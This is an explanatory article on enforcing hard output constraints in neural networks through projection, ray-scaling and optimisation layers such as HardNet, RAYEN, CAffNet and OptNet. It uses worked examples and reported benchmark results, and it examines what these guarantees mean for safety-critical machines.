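# Hard output constraints in neural networks: how optimisation and projection layers enforce them, and what their guarantees are worth in safety-critical systems

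## What a hard output constraint is

A hard output constraint is a condition that every output of a neural network satisfies, whatever the input and whatever the network's weights. Engineers enforce it by adding a final layer that moves any unacceptable output into the set of acceptable ones, either with a formula or by solving a small optimisation problem. The method appeals to people who want to use neural networks in systems that can do damage. *T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions power systems, robot path planning and autonomous driving. The guarantee comes only from the final layer, so it holds even if nobody understands how the rest of the network works.

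### Networks, raw outputs and feasible sets

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as a list of sensor readings, and returns an output y, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The weights θ are a long list of numbers set by training. To train the network, developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want and choose a loss that measures how far an output is from the wanted one. The average loss over the examples is written R(θ). Gradient descent computes the slope of R with respect to each weight, moves all the weights a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇R(θ), where η is the step size, and repeats. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. Training of this kind acts on an average, and only at the example inputs. The network still returns an output for an input unlike any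 of the examples, and the training procedure does not limit what that output can be.

The raw output is what the network produces before anything enforces a constraint. The feasible set is the set of outputs that satisfy all the constraints. An enforcement layer is any final layer that maps the raw output into the feasible set. The constraint violation is the amount by which an output breaks a constraint, and it is zero when the constraint holds.

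Some feasible sets are fixed, such as the angles available to a steering rack that turns at most 30 degrees either way. Others change with the input x and are written C(x). For example, how hard a car must brake depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead. Many input-dependent constraints have the linear form A(x)y ≤ b(x), where the matrix A(x) and the vector b(x) can change with x. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs and the constraint y₁ ≥ x·y₂. At x = 1, the raw output (3, 5) violates the constraint, and the nearest feasible point is (4, 4). At x = 0.5, the same raw output satisfies the constraint, since 3 exceeds 0.5·5 = 2.5.

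*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) classifies enforcement layers by whether they can handle this dependence. Several methods for fixed sets start from an interior point, which the designer can compute once, before deployment. If the set changes with the input, these methods need a new interior point for every x.

The shape of the set also matters, because it affects whether a raw output has a single nearest feasible point. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a set as convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In symbols, if p and q are in the set, then so is t·p + (1 − t)·q for every t from 0 to 1. Linear inequalities always give convex sets. The region outside a round obstacle is not convex, because a straight line between two points on opposite sides runs through the obstacle. A closed, non-empty convex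 set has exactly one point nearest to any raw output, so moving the output to the nearest feasible point has only one possible result. This isn't guaranteed for the region outside the obstacle, since an output at the obstacle's centre is equally near every point on its edge.

### Soft and hard constraints

Developers commonly train a network to satisfy a constraint by adding a penalty for violations to the loss. Training then minimises R(θ) + λV(θ), where R(θ) is the original loss, V(θ) is, for instance, the average squared violation over a sample of inputs, and λ is a positive coefficient. This is a soft constraint. It influences which weights training finds but has no further effect once training ends.

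For an enforcement layer, a hard constraint is one that holds for every input and every setting of the weights, so even an untrained or badly trained network satisfies it. The guarantee depends on conditions on the constraint, not on how the network was trained. Min and Azizan require that C(x) is never empty and that A(x) has full row rank, meaning that no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) applies their layer under the same rank condition to a policy that chooses among 8,640 courses of action. There the layer reduces to a mask that sets the probability of every action outside a certified set to zero and rescales the rest, so the policy cannot pick an uncertified action, however it was trained.

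Simple hard constraints are common in ordinary networks, as Min and Azizan point out. The sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and a rescaled sigmoid can keep a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees. Softmax turns any list of numbers into non-negative ones that sum to 1, which is why classifiers use it to output probabilities. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Zero is the non-negative number nearest to any negative one, so a ReLU at the output is a simple projection layer, an enforcement layer that returns the feasible point nearest to the raw output. All three functions keep outputs within fixed sets of a very regular shape. The research problem is to keep outputs within sets that have many faces and change with the input.

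### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

One difficulty is that the weight λ sets the rate at which accuracy is traded for compliance, but does not set a limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, gives a simple example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty, so that the problem is to minimise cos x + c·sin x, no coefficient c gives that answer. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the limit is broken. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which over-satisfies the limit and gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1, the two endpoints tie.

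Ramirez and colleagues direct this criticism at penalties on the constrained quantity itself, and they exempt classical penalties, which apply only to the violation. But if a classical penalty is the squared violation, the minimum generally meets the constraint exactly only as the penalty's weight grows without bound. A penalty on violations also vanishes, along with its gradient, wherever the constraint holds, so the next training step can violate the constraint to fit the data better, and the penalty acts only afterwards. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, call this constraint drift and measured how often it matters. They fitted a function of one variable to 100 noisy points under the requirement that it never decrease, penalised violations at 200 grid points, and checked the result at 10,000. Only 2 of 100 training runs with the penalty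 had no violations, compared with all 100 runs of an architecture that can only represent non-decreasing functions.

The violations in that test were tiny and occurred, on average, at 0.6 per cent of the points checked, which would not matter to someone fitting a sales curve. Another soft method, Wiedemann and colleagues' own, trains a second network to supply a valid target, and it also passed all 100 runs. But when they tested convexity constraints on functions of four and five variables, every run of their method showed some violation. An architecture convex by construction showed none, though it was somewhat less accurate. A test that finds no violations at 10,000 points shows only that the constraint holds at those points. They therefore recommend using an architecture that guarantees the constraint wherever one exists.

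*DiffSlack* (2026) adds that a soft constraint works only as well as the training data cover the inputs that matter. Min and Azizan's experiment with piecewise constraints shows how much can go wrong when coverage is poor. The networks learn a function of one variable on the interval from −2 to 2. The constraint on the output has four pieces: a curved floor for x up to −1, a ceiling at zero from −1 to 0, another curved floor from 0 to 1, and a sloping ceiling beyond 1. The feasible set at each x is a half-line, and therefore convex, but its boundary changes abruptly as x varies. All the networks are the same size and train on 50 labelled points drawn at random from [−1.2, 1.2], which covers very little of the two outer regions. They are tested on 401 points across the full interval.

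Min and Azizan compared a plain network, a penalised network, HardNet and DC3, an earlier method that corrects the output by a limited number of gradient steps. They later repeated the comparison with training data from the whole interval. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Maximum violation, data from [−1.2, 1.2] | Mean squared error | Maximum violation, data from [−2, 2] | Mean squared error |
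|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.16 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Penalised network | 3.70 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| DC3 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| HardNet | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |

The true function ranges from −2 to 5, so a violation above 3 is close to half its range. The penalised network did slightly worse than the plain one, but five runs with standard deviations of about 0.25 to 0.3 are not enough to conclude that penalties do harm. It is safer to conclude only that the penalty gave no protection where there were no data. When the data covered the whole input range, the violations shrank a great deal but did not disappear. HardNet's violation is zero whatever the data, because with a single output its layer clips the raw output, returning the floor if the output is below it and the ceiling if the output is above it.

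HardNet's much lower error in the first comparison calls for more caution, because the constraints lie close to the true function. At x = −2 the floor equals the true value, 5, and at x = 2 the ceiling is −1.5 where the true value is −2. Clipping to these bounds therefore gives nearly the right answer in the outer regions, even without training data there. Once the training data covered those regions, the advantage disappeared, and HardNet's error was marginally the highest of the four. The experiment establishes the guarantee and shows that an informative constraint can make up for missing data.

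### An earlier meaning of "hard"

*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) uses "hard constraint" differently, to mean a condition on the weights during training. Training minimises the objective R(θ) subject to the constraints holding exactly at a collection of sampled inputs. The network's architecture is unchanged, and after training nothing enforces the constraints on the output for a new input.

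Márquez-Neila and colleagues tested hard constraints by training networks to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, using about 162,000 images of people walking. Six constraints expressed the symmetry of the body, such as equal lengths for the left and right forearm. Classical constrained optimisation solves a large system of linear equations at each step, and many people thought this was hopeless for networks with millions of weights. The researchers showed that it can be done with an iterative solver that never forms the full matrix. However, the hard-constrained networks were no more accurate than networks trained with penalties, and they met the constraints no better. They did not fully meet them even on the training images. Training was also 10 to 100 times slower on average.

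They suggest that memory limits each step to a small subset of the constraints, so a step that satisfies one subset can undo the previous step's progress. The equations for different images are also nearly redundant, which makes the computed steps erratic. They tested this on an artificial problem with a million variables and 200 slightly incompatible constraints, enforced 20 at a time. They saw the same behaviour, and penalties again did better.

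That argument is fair against one way of training, but it does not apply to enforcement layers, which have to satisfy the constraints for only one input at a time, each time the network is used. Most of the methods in current use came later, including HardNet (2024). *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) handles general convex constraints with an iterative projection, and *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions.

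### From constrained outputs to a safe machine

People who put an enforcement layer on a controller usually want to show something about the machine, such as that the car will not hit the vehicle in front. A fact about the controller's outputs is not enough to show this. In their control experiment, where a simulated unicycle has to pass two elliptical obstacles, Min and Azizan also assume that a feasible command always exists, that the equations of motion are known, and that the vehicle starts inside a safe region which the designers have already described mathematically. The full argument from the layer to the machine has six premises.

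1. The layer returns a point of its feasible set, in time. Whatever the raw output, the number that leaves the computer satisfies the constraint, and it arrives before the controller needs it.

2. That set is never empty where the system can go. In every situation the car can get into, at least one command satisfies all the constraints at once.

3. Commands in the set keep the physical state safe. The state is the list of quantities that describe the machine and its surroundings at a moment, such as positions and speeds, and the safe set is the collection of states that count as safe. The premise says that a car which starts in the safe set and receives only feasible commands never leaves it.

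4. The system builds the set from the true state. If the braking constraint depends on the gap ahead, the gap that enters the calculation is the real one, although the car has only cameras, radar and software from which to estimate it.

5. The safe set captures what safety requires. Somebody has to write down which states are acceptable, and the layer takes that description as it finds it. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* is explicit that the layer does not decide which actions belong to the certified set. The premise says that the description leaves out nothing that matters, for example a pedestrian when the constraint mentions only vehicles.

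6. All of this holds together in the system as built. One might establish premise 3 for dry roads and premise 4 for daylight. The last premise says that the other five hold at the same time, in one working machine, throughout the conditions in which people will use it.

Therefore the machine is safe.

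## Layers that enforce constraints by formula

The argument's first premise is that the layer returns a feasible point on time, whatever the raw output. A closed formula is the most direct way to satisfy this premise, because it takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps, without iterating to convergence. Such formulas exist only for some shapes of feasible set. The best-known ones handle linear inequalities and build on the case of a single inequality.

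### One inequality

Let f be the raw output and a·y ≤ b the constraint, where a is a vector with one entry per output, b is a number, and a·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. The points with a·y = b form a flat boundary, and a is perpendicular to it. If a·f ≤ b, the raw output is feasible and is its own nearest feasible point. Otherwise the shortest way back runs perpendicular to the boundary, so the nearest feasible point is f − t·a for some positive t. It lies on the boundary when a·(f − t·a) = b, which gives t = (a·f − b)/‖a‖², where ‖a‖² = a·a is the squared length of a. ReLU covers both cases in one expression:

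P(f) = f − a · ReLU(a·f − b)/‖a‖²

At x = 1, HardNet's example constraint is y₁ ≥ y₂, or −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. For the raw output f = (3, 5), a·f = −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 1. Subtracting ta = (−1, 1) from (3, 5) gives (4, 4).

Min and Azizan note that control researchers used this formula before HardNet, for instance to keep learned models of motion stable. The formula has a well-defined slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train the network with the layer in place. But the layer discards some information. The raw output (2, 6) also goes to (4, 4), as does every other infeasible point whose entries sum to 8. Moving the raw output along this line of points doesn't change the final output, so training gets no signal in that direction.

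### Several inequalities at once

With two or more inequalities, correcting them one after another can fail, since the step that repairs the second may break the first. Finding the nearest point that satisfies all of them generally takes an iterative solver. Min and Azizan return to a single formula by accepting a feasible point that need not be the nearest. Their layer for linear constraints, HardNet-Aff, uses the two-sided form bˡ ≤ A y ≤ bᵘ. Each row of the matrix A combines the outputs into one number, and the vectors bˡ and bᵘ hold the lower and upper limits on those numbers. All three can depend on x. A one-sided constraint has an infinite limit on its other side, and an equality has two equal limits. The layer computes

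P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − A f) − ReLU(A f − bᵘ)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹.

The term in brackets gives, for each row, how far the raw output falls below the lower limit or exceeds the upper one. The pseudoinverse A⁺ converts these amounts into a change in the outputs. Multiplying the formula by A shows the effect on each row, because A A⁺ is the identity matrix. A row outside its limits moves exactly to the limit it violated, and a row within its limits keeps its value.

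Because HardNet-Aff keeps those values fixed, its result can differ from the nearest feasible point. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, and the raw output is (3, 0), which violates only the first. The nearest feasible point is (1, 0), at a distance of 2. HardNet-Aff holds the sum y₁ + y₂ at 3, so it returns (1, 2), at a distance of about 2.8, changing the second output although no constraint required it. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection, because the output moves parallel to the boundary of every constraint that it already satisfied. With more than one constraint, HardNet-Aff is therefore an enforcement layer but not, in general, a projection layer in the nearest-point sense.

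The two answers agree when the rows of A are perpendicular, as they are for separate limits on separate outputs, but they can be very far apart when the rows are nearly parallel. For example, if the second constraint is y₁ + 0.01·y₂ ≤ 4, the nearest feasible point is still (1, 0), but HardNet-Aff returns (1, 200). Both points satisfy the constraints, but the second would probably be unsuitable as a motor command. A limit on y₂ would rule it out but add a third row to A, and the formula cannot handle three rows for two outputs.

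This restriction comes from Min and Azizan's condition that A has full row rank, which makes A Aᵀ invertible but also means that A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. Full row rank almost guarantees their other condition, that the feasible set is never empty. When the rows are independent, the outputs can attain any combination of row values, so the constraints can conflict only if a lower limit exceeds its own upper limit. The formula therefore does not cover cases where many potentially conflicting requirements apply to few outputs.

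The layer works well where its assumptions hold. Min and Azizan tested it on the problem of minimising ½yᵀQy + pᵀsin(y) over 100 variables, subject to 50 inequalities and to 50 equalities of the form Cy = x. The sine applies to each entry of y and makes the objective non-convex. The network takes x, a vector of 50 numbers between −1 and 1, and learns to output the solution directly. They set the inequality limits so that a feasible y exists for every x, then trained on 10,000 inputs with the objective as the loss. The problem has 100 constraints for 100 outputs, the most the rank assumption permits. The table gives averages over five runs, and a lower objective is better.

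| Method | Objective | Equalities violated, of 50 | Time on the test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT, an iterative solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 ms | 1,344 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 ms | 3,607 s |
| Penalised network | −13.13 | 50 | 0.37 ms | 78 s |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 50 | 0.32 ms | 78 s |

HardNet-Aff came within 1.3 per cent of the solver's objective in less than a hundredth of the time. The plain network's objective looks better only because its outputs are far from feasible. HardNet-Aff took about 17 times as long to train as the plain network, which matters little if training happens once. The running times are for the test set, so they don't measure how long a controller would wait for a single decision.

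### More constraints than outputs

Ordinary machines easily exceed the limit on the number of rows in A. Suppose a vehicle has two commands, u₁ and u₂, each bounded between −1 and 1, and one safety inequality, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The bounds take two rows and the safety inequality takes a third. Three rows with two entries each are always linearly dependent, so A Aᵀ has no inverse.

A better way of computing the inverse would not help, as the raw output (1, 1) shows. This output satisfies both limits but violates the safety inequality by 1. HardNet-Aff's rule would require holding u₁ and u₂ at 1 while reducing their sum to 1, which is impossible. With a more general pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, the layer would return (2/3, 2/3). The sum would be 4/3, which still violates the safety inequality, even though many commands, including (0.5, 0.5), satisfy all the constraints.

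Enforcing only the safety inequality in the layer and clipping each command to its limits afterwards can also fail. Suppose the safety inequality is u₁ + 0.5·u₂ ≤ −1 and the raw output is (−0.5, 1). The single-inequality formula gives (−1.3, 0.6), and clipping u₁ to its lower limit of −1 changes this to (−1, 0.6). The left side of the inequality is then −0.7, so the clipped command violates it, even though (−1, 0) would have met every constraint.

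*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank assumption by trying subsets of the constraints. If the raw output is feasible, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, for every subset with no more constraints than there are outputs, the layer treats those constraints as equalities and moves the raw output to a point where they hold. It discards any candidate that violates another constraint and returns the remaining candidate nearest to the raw output. If the feasible set is not empty, at least one candidate always remains, because the set has a corner, edge or face on which a small enough subset of the constraints, taken as equalities, guarantees the rest. For the raw output (1, 1), the candidate from the safety inequality alone is (0.5, 0.5), which also satisfies the limits.

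A second network can add a shift along the chosen edge or face, so training can find a better point there than the nearest one. Without the shift, the layer is an exact nearest-point projection. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing among candidates can make the command jump when the input changes only slightly.

The amount of computation depends on how many subsets there are. With m one-sided constraints there are at most 2ᵐ − 1, and exactly that many when there are at least as many outputs as constraints. Twenty constraints could then give more than a million candidates for every decision. But a vehicle with two commands needs only single constraints and pairs, so 20 constraints give 210 candidates, and the five in the first vehicle example (four limits and the safety inequality) give 15. For larger problems, Zhao and colleagues offer a reduced version that tries only single constraints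 and subsets of the largest size.

In a test on a small version of the optimisation problem, with five inequalities and three equalities for five outputs, HardNet-Aff, used outside its assumptions, violated nearly every equality, by up to about 0.014. CAffNet violated no constraints, and its objective of −0.343 was close to the solver's −0.349. For 1,000 test inputs, CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds and its reduced version took 714, compared with 1.76 for HardNet-Aff and about 25,700 for the solver. A layer that has to search therefore loses most of HardNet-Aff's speed advantage over a solver.

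Another comparison by Zhao and colleagues is less telling. HardNet-Aff showed small violations on the piecewise function of one variable, where Min and Azizan had found none. Zhao and colleagues gave the layer more constraints than its one output allows, whereas Min and Azizan had combined the four pieces into a single constraint that changes with x. Combining the constraints solves the problem in that case, but it can't for the vehicle with two commands, where all three rows apply at once.

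When the matrix has no inverse, a solution that takes less computation is to add a small positive number to its diagonal before inverting it. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) describes this damping in HardNet++. The inverse then always exists, but a single step no longer meets the constraints exactly, so HardNet++ repeats the step.

### Moving along a ray

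Dependent rows cause no difficulty if the designer can supply one point strictly inside the feasible set. The layer starts there, moves towards the raw output, and stops at the boundary if it gets that far. Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, use this method for convex sets that do not change with the input. Before deployment, a solver finds an interior point z₀ that leaves as much slack as possible in the constraints. The network then produces a step v from z₀, and the layer returns

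z₀ + min(1/κ, ‖v‖) · v/‖v‖,

where 1/κ is the distance from z₀ to the boundary in the direction of v. For linear constraints aⱼ·y ≤ bⱼ, κ is the largest value of (aⱼ·v/‖v‖)/(bⱼ − aⱼ·z₀), or zero if every value is negative. The numerator is the rate at which the step uses up the slack in constraint j, and the denominator is the slack available at z₀. Each extra constraint adds one division, and their rank doesn't matter.

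In the first vehicle example, (0, 0) is an interior point. A step from there towards (1, 0.5) stops at about (0.67, 0.33), while the nearest feasible point is (0.75, 0.25), so this layer is not a nearest-point projection either. It does cover more constraint shapes than HardNet-Aff. For convex quadratic constraints, κ is the root of a quadratic equation. The same is true of second-order-cone constraints, in which the length of a vector must not exceed a linear function of the output. For linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix built from the outputs to have no negative eigenvalues, κ comes from a largest eigenvalue. Tordesillas and colleagues found that imposing 1,000 quadratic constraints on 1,000 outputs added less than 8 milliseconds per sample, in batches of 2,000 on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. The figure may differ for a controller that handles one sample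 at a time.

The layer was also tested on a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. A network sets target joint positions 50 times a second, and a conventional controller converts them into joint torques 400 times a second. The layer then limits four things: each torque, the total of the absolute torques in each leg, the same total for the whole robot, and a weighted sum of squared torques. The totals represent electric current, and the weighted sum represents heat. Clipping each torque separately cannot enforce the last three limits, because each depends on several joints at once. Both in simulation and on the robot, the torque commands broke all four kinds of limit without the layer and none with it.

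Motor limits are an easy case because they stay fixed and zero torque is always well inside them. Tordesillas and colleagues show that the layer also handles changing constraints if some known point, such as zero, always stays strictly inside them. Otherwise a solver has to find a new interior point for every input, which they say can take a lot of computation. A braking constraint is an example, since zero is not a feasible command for a car that has to brake.

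Ray scaling also loses information during training. Once the step is long enough to leave the set, the output depends only on the step's direction. The raw outputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give (0.5, 0.5), so training can turn the step but has no direct signal to shorten it. Schneider and Kuhn, in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer to avoid this. If q(f) is the point that ordinary ray scaling returns for a raw output f, their layer returns

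z₀ + r(‖f − z₀‖²) · (q(f) − z₀),

where the factor r starts above zero and rises towards 1 with distance, without ever reaching it. One of the forms they suggest is r(ρ) = 0.5 + 0.5·ρ/(ρ + 1), with particular constants filled in. It sends (1, 1) to about (0.42, 0.42) and (2, 2) to about (0.47, 0.47). Different raw outputs always give different results, all strictly inside the set. No direction of change is lost completely, although the signal fades for raw outputs far outside.

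The layer approaches the boundary but never reaches it. This is a drawback because the best action is often on the boundary, for instance when a car must brake as hard as it can. The layer also moves outputs that were already feasible. With the same r, (0.2, 0) becomes about (0.10, 0). Developers therefore have to train the network with the layer in place and cannot add it to a finished one.

In a portfolio-selection test, Schneider and Kuhn obtained an average Sharpe ratio (return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for nearest-point projection. On a ride-sharing task, their layer and RAYEN both served 84 per cent of demand, and nearest-point projection served 72 per cent. These results, averaged over five runs, show the advantage of ray-based layers over training through a nearest-point projection more clearly than any advantage of the soft version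 over the hard one. Tordesillas and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to plan trajectories. On one of their two problems, training through a nearest-point projection gave a cost 11.8 times the optimum, compared with 1.01 times for RAYEN. But a network trained with a suitable penalty and projected only afterwards reached 1.02 times the optimum, so the projection worsened results mainly when it was used during training.

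*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) handles sets that change with the input by replacing the fixed interior point with a second function. A task network, trained for accuracy, produces one output, and a safe network produces a feasible output for the same input. The layer returns the mixture (1 − α)·task + α·safe, with α between 0 and 1. To choose α, it computes the slack of each constraint at both outputs. Slack is the margin by which an output satisfies a constraint, and it is negative when the constraint is violated. If the slack is −1 at the task output and 1 at the safe output, it is zero halfway between them, so α = 0.5 is just enough. In general, a violated constraint with slack s at the task output and s′ at the safe output needs α = −s/(s′ − s), and the layer uses the largest such value. Before this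 step, a separate formula makes the task output satisfy any equality constraints.

The safe network is, in practice, a linear function of the input. Before deployment, a solver chooses its coefficients so that it satisfies every constraint, with as much margin as possible, for all inputs in a declared range. Such a function is called a linear decision rule, a term from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work in every case within a given range. The guarantee holds only within the declared range. In tests on scheduling electricity generation, that range was demand within 10 to 40 per cent of its nominal value, depending on the grid.

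On five grids, with up to 1,527 outputs, the method violated no constraint, and its average cost was at most 1.3 per cent above the optimum. The linear rule alone cost 9 to 31 per cent more than the optimum, so nearly all the quality of the solutions came from the task network. Constante Flores and colleagues timed the test cases one at a time, and the commercial solver Gurobi was faster than the network on the three smallest grids and on a portfolio problem. For a grid with 30 nodes, Gurobi took 0.98 milliseconds and the network 2.2. These problems are easier for a solver than Min and Azizan's non-convex one, and speed is a reason to use a formula on problems of this kind only when they are large.

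### Universal approximation under constraints

Universal approximation theorems show that an enforcement layer does not meet its constraints trivially, by returning the same feasible output for every input. In the classical theorem, a plain network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, staying within any chosen tolerance everywhere on that set. Min and Azizan prove a counterpart for HardNet-Aff, which applies when the set of inputs is closed and bounded, A(x) is continuous, and the two assumptions about feasibility and rank hold. Under these conditions, for every continuous function g that satisfies the constraints and every ε > 0, there is a network whose output after the layer satisfies the constraints and stays within ε of g.

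The proof shows that the layer can enlarge the network's error only by a bounded factor. Since g satisfies the constraints, the raw output f can violate them only to the extent that it differs from g. The violation is at most ‖A‖·‖g − f‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The correction is at most ‖A⁺‖ times the violation. Adding the original error, and counting lower and upper limits separately, gives

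‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖g − f‖.

The factor in brackets is at most some constant K on a closed and bounded set of inputs. By the classical theorem, some plain network stays within ε/K of g, so the constrained network that the layer produces from it stays within ε of g.

The constant can be large: it is about 400 for the nearly parallel constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01·y₂ ≤ 4, so the proof requires a raw network about 400 times more accurate than the final one. A nearest-point projection onto a convex set has K = 1, because it never moves the output further from any feasible target. *SOC-Net* (2026) extends the argument to second-order-cone constraints that change with the input. Its correction leaves feasible outputs unchanged and stretches distances by a bounded factor, which is sufficient for the proof. Zhao and colleagues, Schneider and Kuhn, and Constante Flores and colleagues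 prove similar theorems for their own layers.

All these theorems prove that a good constrained network exists, but not that training will find it. Tordesillas and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training the same network with the same RAYEN layer in two ways. One version used the layer's true derivative, and the other computed gradients as if the layer were absent. Both could represent the same functions, and neither violated a constraint. On test inputs like those used in training, the first version came within 1.4 per cent of the optimal cost, while the second version's cost was about 2.5 times the optimum.

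Constante Flores and colleagues saw a similar effect on the 30-node grid. When they trained the task network first to imitate the safe network and then to reduce cost, the average gap to the optimum was 0.00 per cent. When they skipped the first stage, the gap was 10.60 per cent, about the same as for the linear rule alone. On the other four grids, skipping that stage made little difference. In both cases every output was feasible, so a check for violations would not have shown that training had gone badly.

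The theorems also cover only target functions that satisfy the constraints. If a designer writes y₁ ≤ 1 and the correct output at some input is 3, every network with the layer is wrong there by at least 2, regardless of its size or training. If the designer forgets a constraint, the theorems still hold, and the network can approximate an unsafe function as closely as a safe one. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate, and they recommend independent validation and monitoring before anyone relies on the method in a safety-critical system.

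## Layers that solve an optimisation problem

HardNet-Aff's formula works only if there are no more constraints than outputs, and ray scaling needs a known interior point. A numerical solver has neither restriction. An optimisation layer outputs the solution of an optimisation problem set up by earlier layers, so any constraint the solver can handle can be imposed on the network's output. This requires solving the problem every time the network runs and, during training, also calculating how the solution changes when the problem changes.

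### A quadratic program as a layer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, turned the quadratic program (QP) into a network layer. A QP minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints:

minimise ½yᵀQy + qᵀy over y, subject to Ay = b and Gy ≤ h.

Earlier layers compute some or all of the matrices Q, A and G and the vectors q, b and h, and the optimisation layer outputs the minimising y. A projection layer is the special case in which Q is the identity matrix and q = −r, where r is the raw output, because ½yᵀy − rᵀy differs from ½‖y − r‖² only by a constant. Other choices of Q can, for instance, penalise a change in steering more heavily than an equal change in acceleration.

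Amos and Kolter also let training choose the constraints. In one experiment, they trained a layer on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles and their solutions without supplying the rules. Training adjusted the matrix A until the layer solved most new puzzles. Every output satisfies the learned constraints, but nothing guarantees that these are the rules of Sudoku. For a safety guarantee, A, b, G and h have to come from the designer or from a fixed calculation on the input, so that training affects only the objective. The program must also be feasible, or the layer has no solution to return.

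The time needed to solve a QP exactly grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. In 2017 Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables, and much lower for real-time use. Their solver handles many small problems in parallel on a graphics processor. It solved 128 QPs, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

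### Gradients from the optimality conditions

To train the earlier layers, gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to the data of the QP. No formula gives y directly, but y satisfies a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They involve a multiplier νⱼ for each equality and a multiplier λᵢ for each inequality:

- Qy + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
- Ay = b and Gy ≤ h
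- λ ≥ 0
- λᵢ(Gy − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i

The multiplier λᵢ is the rate at which the best attainable objective improves as inequality i is relaxed. The last condition makes λᵢ zero if inequality i has slack at the solution. An inequality that holds with equality is called active. When Q has no negative eigenvalues, the program is convex, and any y that satisfies these conditions with some multipliers is a solution.

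Suppose q changes by a small amount dq. The new solution satisfies the same conditions, so differentiating the equations shows how y, ν and λ must change:

- Q dy + Aᵀdν + Gᵀdλ = −dq
- A dy = 0
- λᵢ(G dy)ᵢ + (Gy − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0

The solver has already found y and λ, so these are linear equations in the unknowns dy, dν and dλ. Changes in the other data only add known terms to the right-hand sides. This technique is called implicit differentiation because it finds the derivative of y from equations that y satisfies.

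Training needs only the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs, not the full table of derivatives. Let K be the matrix of coefficients on the left, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output y. The layer solves one linear system, Kᵀ(d₁, d₂, d₃) = (g, 0, 0). The slope of the loss with respect to q is −d₁, the slope with respect to b is d₂, and the slope with respect to hᵢ is λᵢ times the i-th entry of d₃. The slopes for Q, A and G follow from the same three vectors. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, uses these slopes to compute the gradients for the weights. OptNet's solver already factorises nearly the same matrix to find the solution, so the gradients take almost no additional time.

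Magoon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, simplified the calculation. An inactive inequality can be left out of the linear system because removing it doesn't change the solution, even after a small change in the data. The remaining system depends only on the solution and on which inequalities are active. Any solver can supply both, and their software works with more than 15 solvers. An engineer can therefore keep a solver that already has a record in industry and add the derivative afterwards.

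The smallest example has one output and the constraint y ≤ 1. The layer minimises ½(y − r)², so the conditions include y − r + λ = 0 and λ(y − 1) = 0. Differentiating gives

dy + dλ = dr and λ dy + (y − 1) dλ = 0.

For r = 0.4, the solution is y = 0.4 with λ = 0. The second equation becomes −0.6 dλ = 0, so dλ = 0 and dy = dr. The derivative of the output with respect to the raw output is therefore 1. For r = 3, the solution is y = 1 with λ = 2. The second equation becomes 2 dy = 0, so the derivative is 0.

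When r = 1, both λ and y − 1 are zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the system has no unique solution. The output has a kink there as a function of r. Amos and Kolter prove that such points have measure zero if Q is positive definite and A has full row rank, so training rarely reaches one. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a generalised derivative that also covers the kinks of projections onto linear constraints, and a proof that Adam, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent, converges with this derivative.

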